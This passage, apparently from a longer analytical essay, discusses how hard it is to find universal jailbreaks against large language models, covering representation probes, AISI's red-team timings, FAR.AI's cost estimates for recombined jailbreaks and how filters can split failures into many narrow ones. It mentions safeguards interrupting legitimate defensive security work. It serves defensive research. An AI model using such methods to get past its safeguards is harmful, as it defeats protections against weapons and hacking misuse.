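The probe in the last system bears directly on how failures are arranged inside a model. It multiplies the numbers in the model's representations by fixed weights, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough, which amounts to placing one flat boundary in the representation space. Running it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated the representations.

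Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that used every layer of the model. The test set was about 7,000 recorded exchanges, produced by attackers who had contributed nothing to the training data. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks got past the probe, nearly as few as got past a filter that needs much more compute. Most of the attacks fell on the same side of one boundary, however different they looked as text.

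This is a loose kind of clustering, because inputs on the same side of a flat boundary can still be spread over a vast region. The attackers also had not tried to evade this particular probe. Since the probe uses the model's answer as well as the prompt, it may be detecting the dangerous subject that all the exchanges shared rather than any similarity between the tricks. The probe raised more false alarms than the other filters on harmless scientific questions, which are the closest harmless inputs to these attacks. That would be expected if it relied partly on the subject.

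The shared subject may be more useful to a developer than a shared trick. Attackers can invent new tricks, but someone who wants help with a nerve agent still needs an answer about a nerve agent. Filtering by subject works only where the forbidden help has a recognisable subject with few harmless uses, which is truer of biological weapons than of fraud or hacking.

### The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak

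Outside testers have measured how long it takes to defeat such protections. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with AI companies to test leading models by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems up to October 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked.

An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, but more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later. The increase was limited to certain companies and certain kinds of harm. The same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies said jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about five hours.

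More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public attack contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on their safeguards, which also explains why the improvements are so uneven.

The results from 2026 are also mixed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the next model's release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked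 those that AISI had reported.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. Finding a jailbreak that was universal in every field cost an estimated 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and less than 300 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using this method would need more than 14,000 dollars.

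GPT-5.6 resisted a large set of recombined known attacks, although AISI's experts had broken it in every round before its release. The final patches may account for some of the difference. But FAR.AI's toolkit also didn't adjust its attacks after failures, as an expert can. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It describes its results as a minimum standard, not proof of security.

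OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a further improvement. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests every jailbreak found in earlier rounds and runs a 24-hour response team. Retesting can confirm that old patches still work, but it can't show how many other jailbreaks they block.

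The published information on false refusals is less precise. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work, more often than it ultimately intended. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests overall, along with safer answers to harmful ones. These claims can both be true because the hacking safeguards affect only part of the model's use, but without published rates, outsiders can't compare the two effects.

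### Are the failures running out?

Rising effort could mean that few jailbreaks remain, or only that the remaining ones are harder to find. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours does not show which, because the expert used an already public weakness against the first model but had to invent a new attack against the second. A developer could produce much the same increase by blocking every published jailbreak while leaving all the unpublished ones in place.

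Repeated rounds of testing are more informative. If only a few universal jailbreaks existed and the developer patched each one, later rounds should take much longer and eventually find nothing. AISI succeeded in every round on GPT-5.6, which suggests that the model was far from that point before its release. Anthropic's results look more favourable, since its newest filters allowed only one broad jailbreak in 198,000 attempts.

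But those counts include only broad jailbreaks. A filter could break up a large group of failures into many small ones, so that attackers can't use a single method to get answers to most of the questions but can still get each answer with a separate method. Training image classifiers against universal perturbations had a similar effect. It stopped nearly all of those perturbations but left the classifiers open to attacks made for a single image. In the first test of Anthropic's filters, participants obtained some harmful information without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a filter still helps against attackers who need dozens of answers, because they have to start again for each question, but it helps much less against those who need only one or two.

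Hours of expert work are also an unstable measure of the size of a set of failures. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once the search is automated, people need far less time to find the same set of failures.

A better estimate would come from comparing what independent teams find. If two teams each discover ten jailbreaks and five are the same, the simplest estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if both teams try similar attacks, as people who have read the same papers probably would. The teams would also have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, and the answer might depend on whether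 they compared the wording, the trick or the model's representation.
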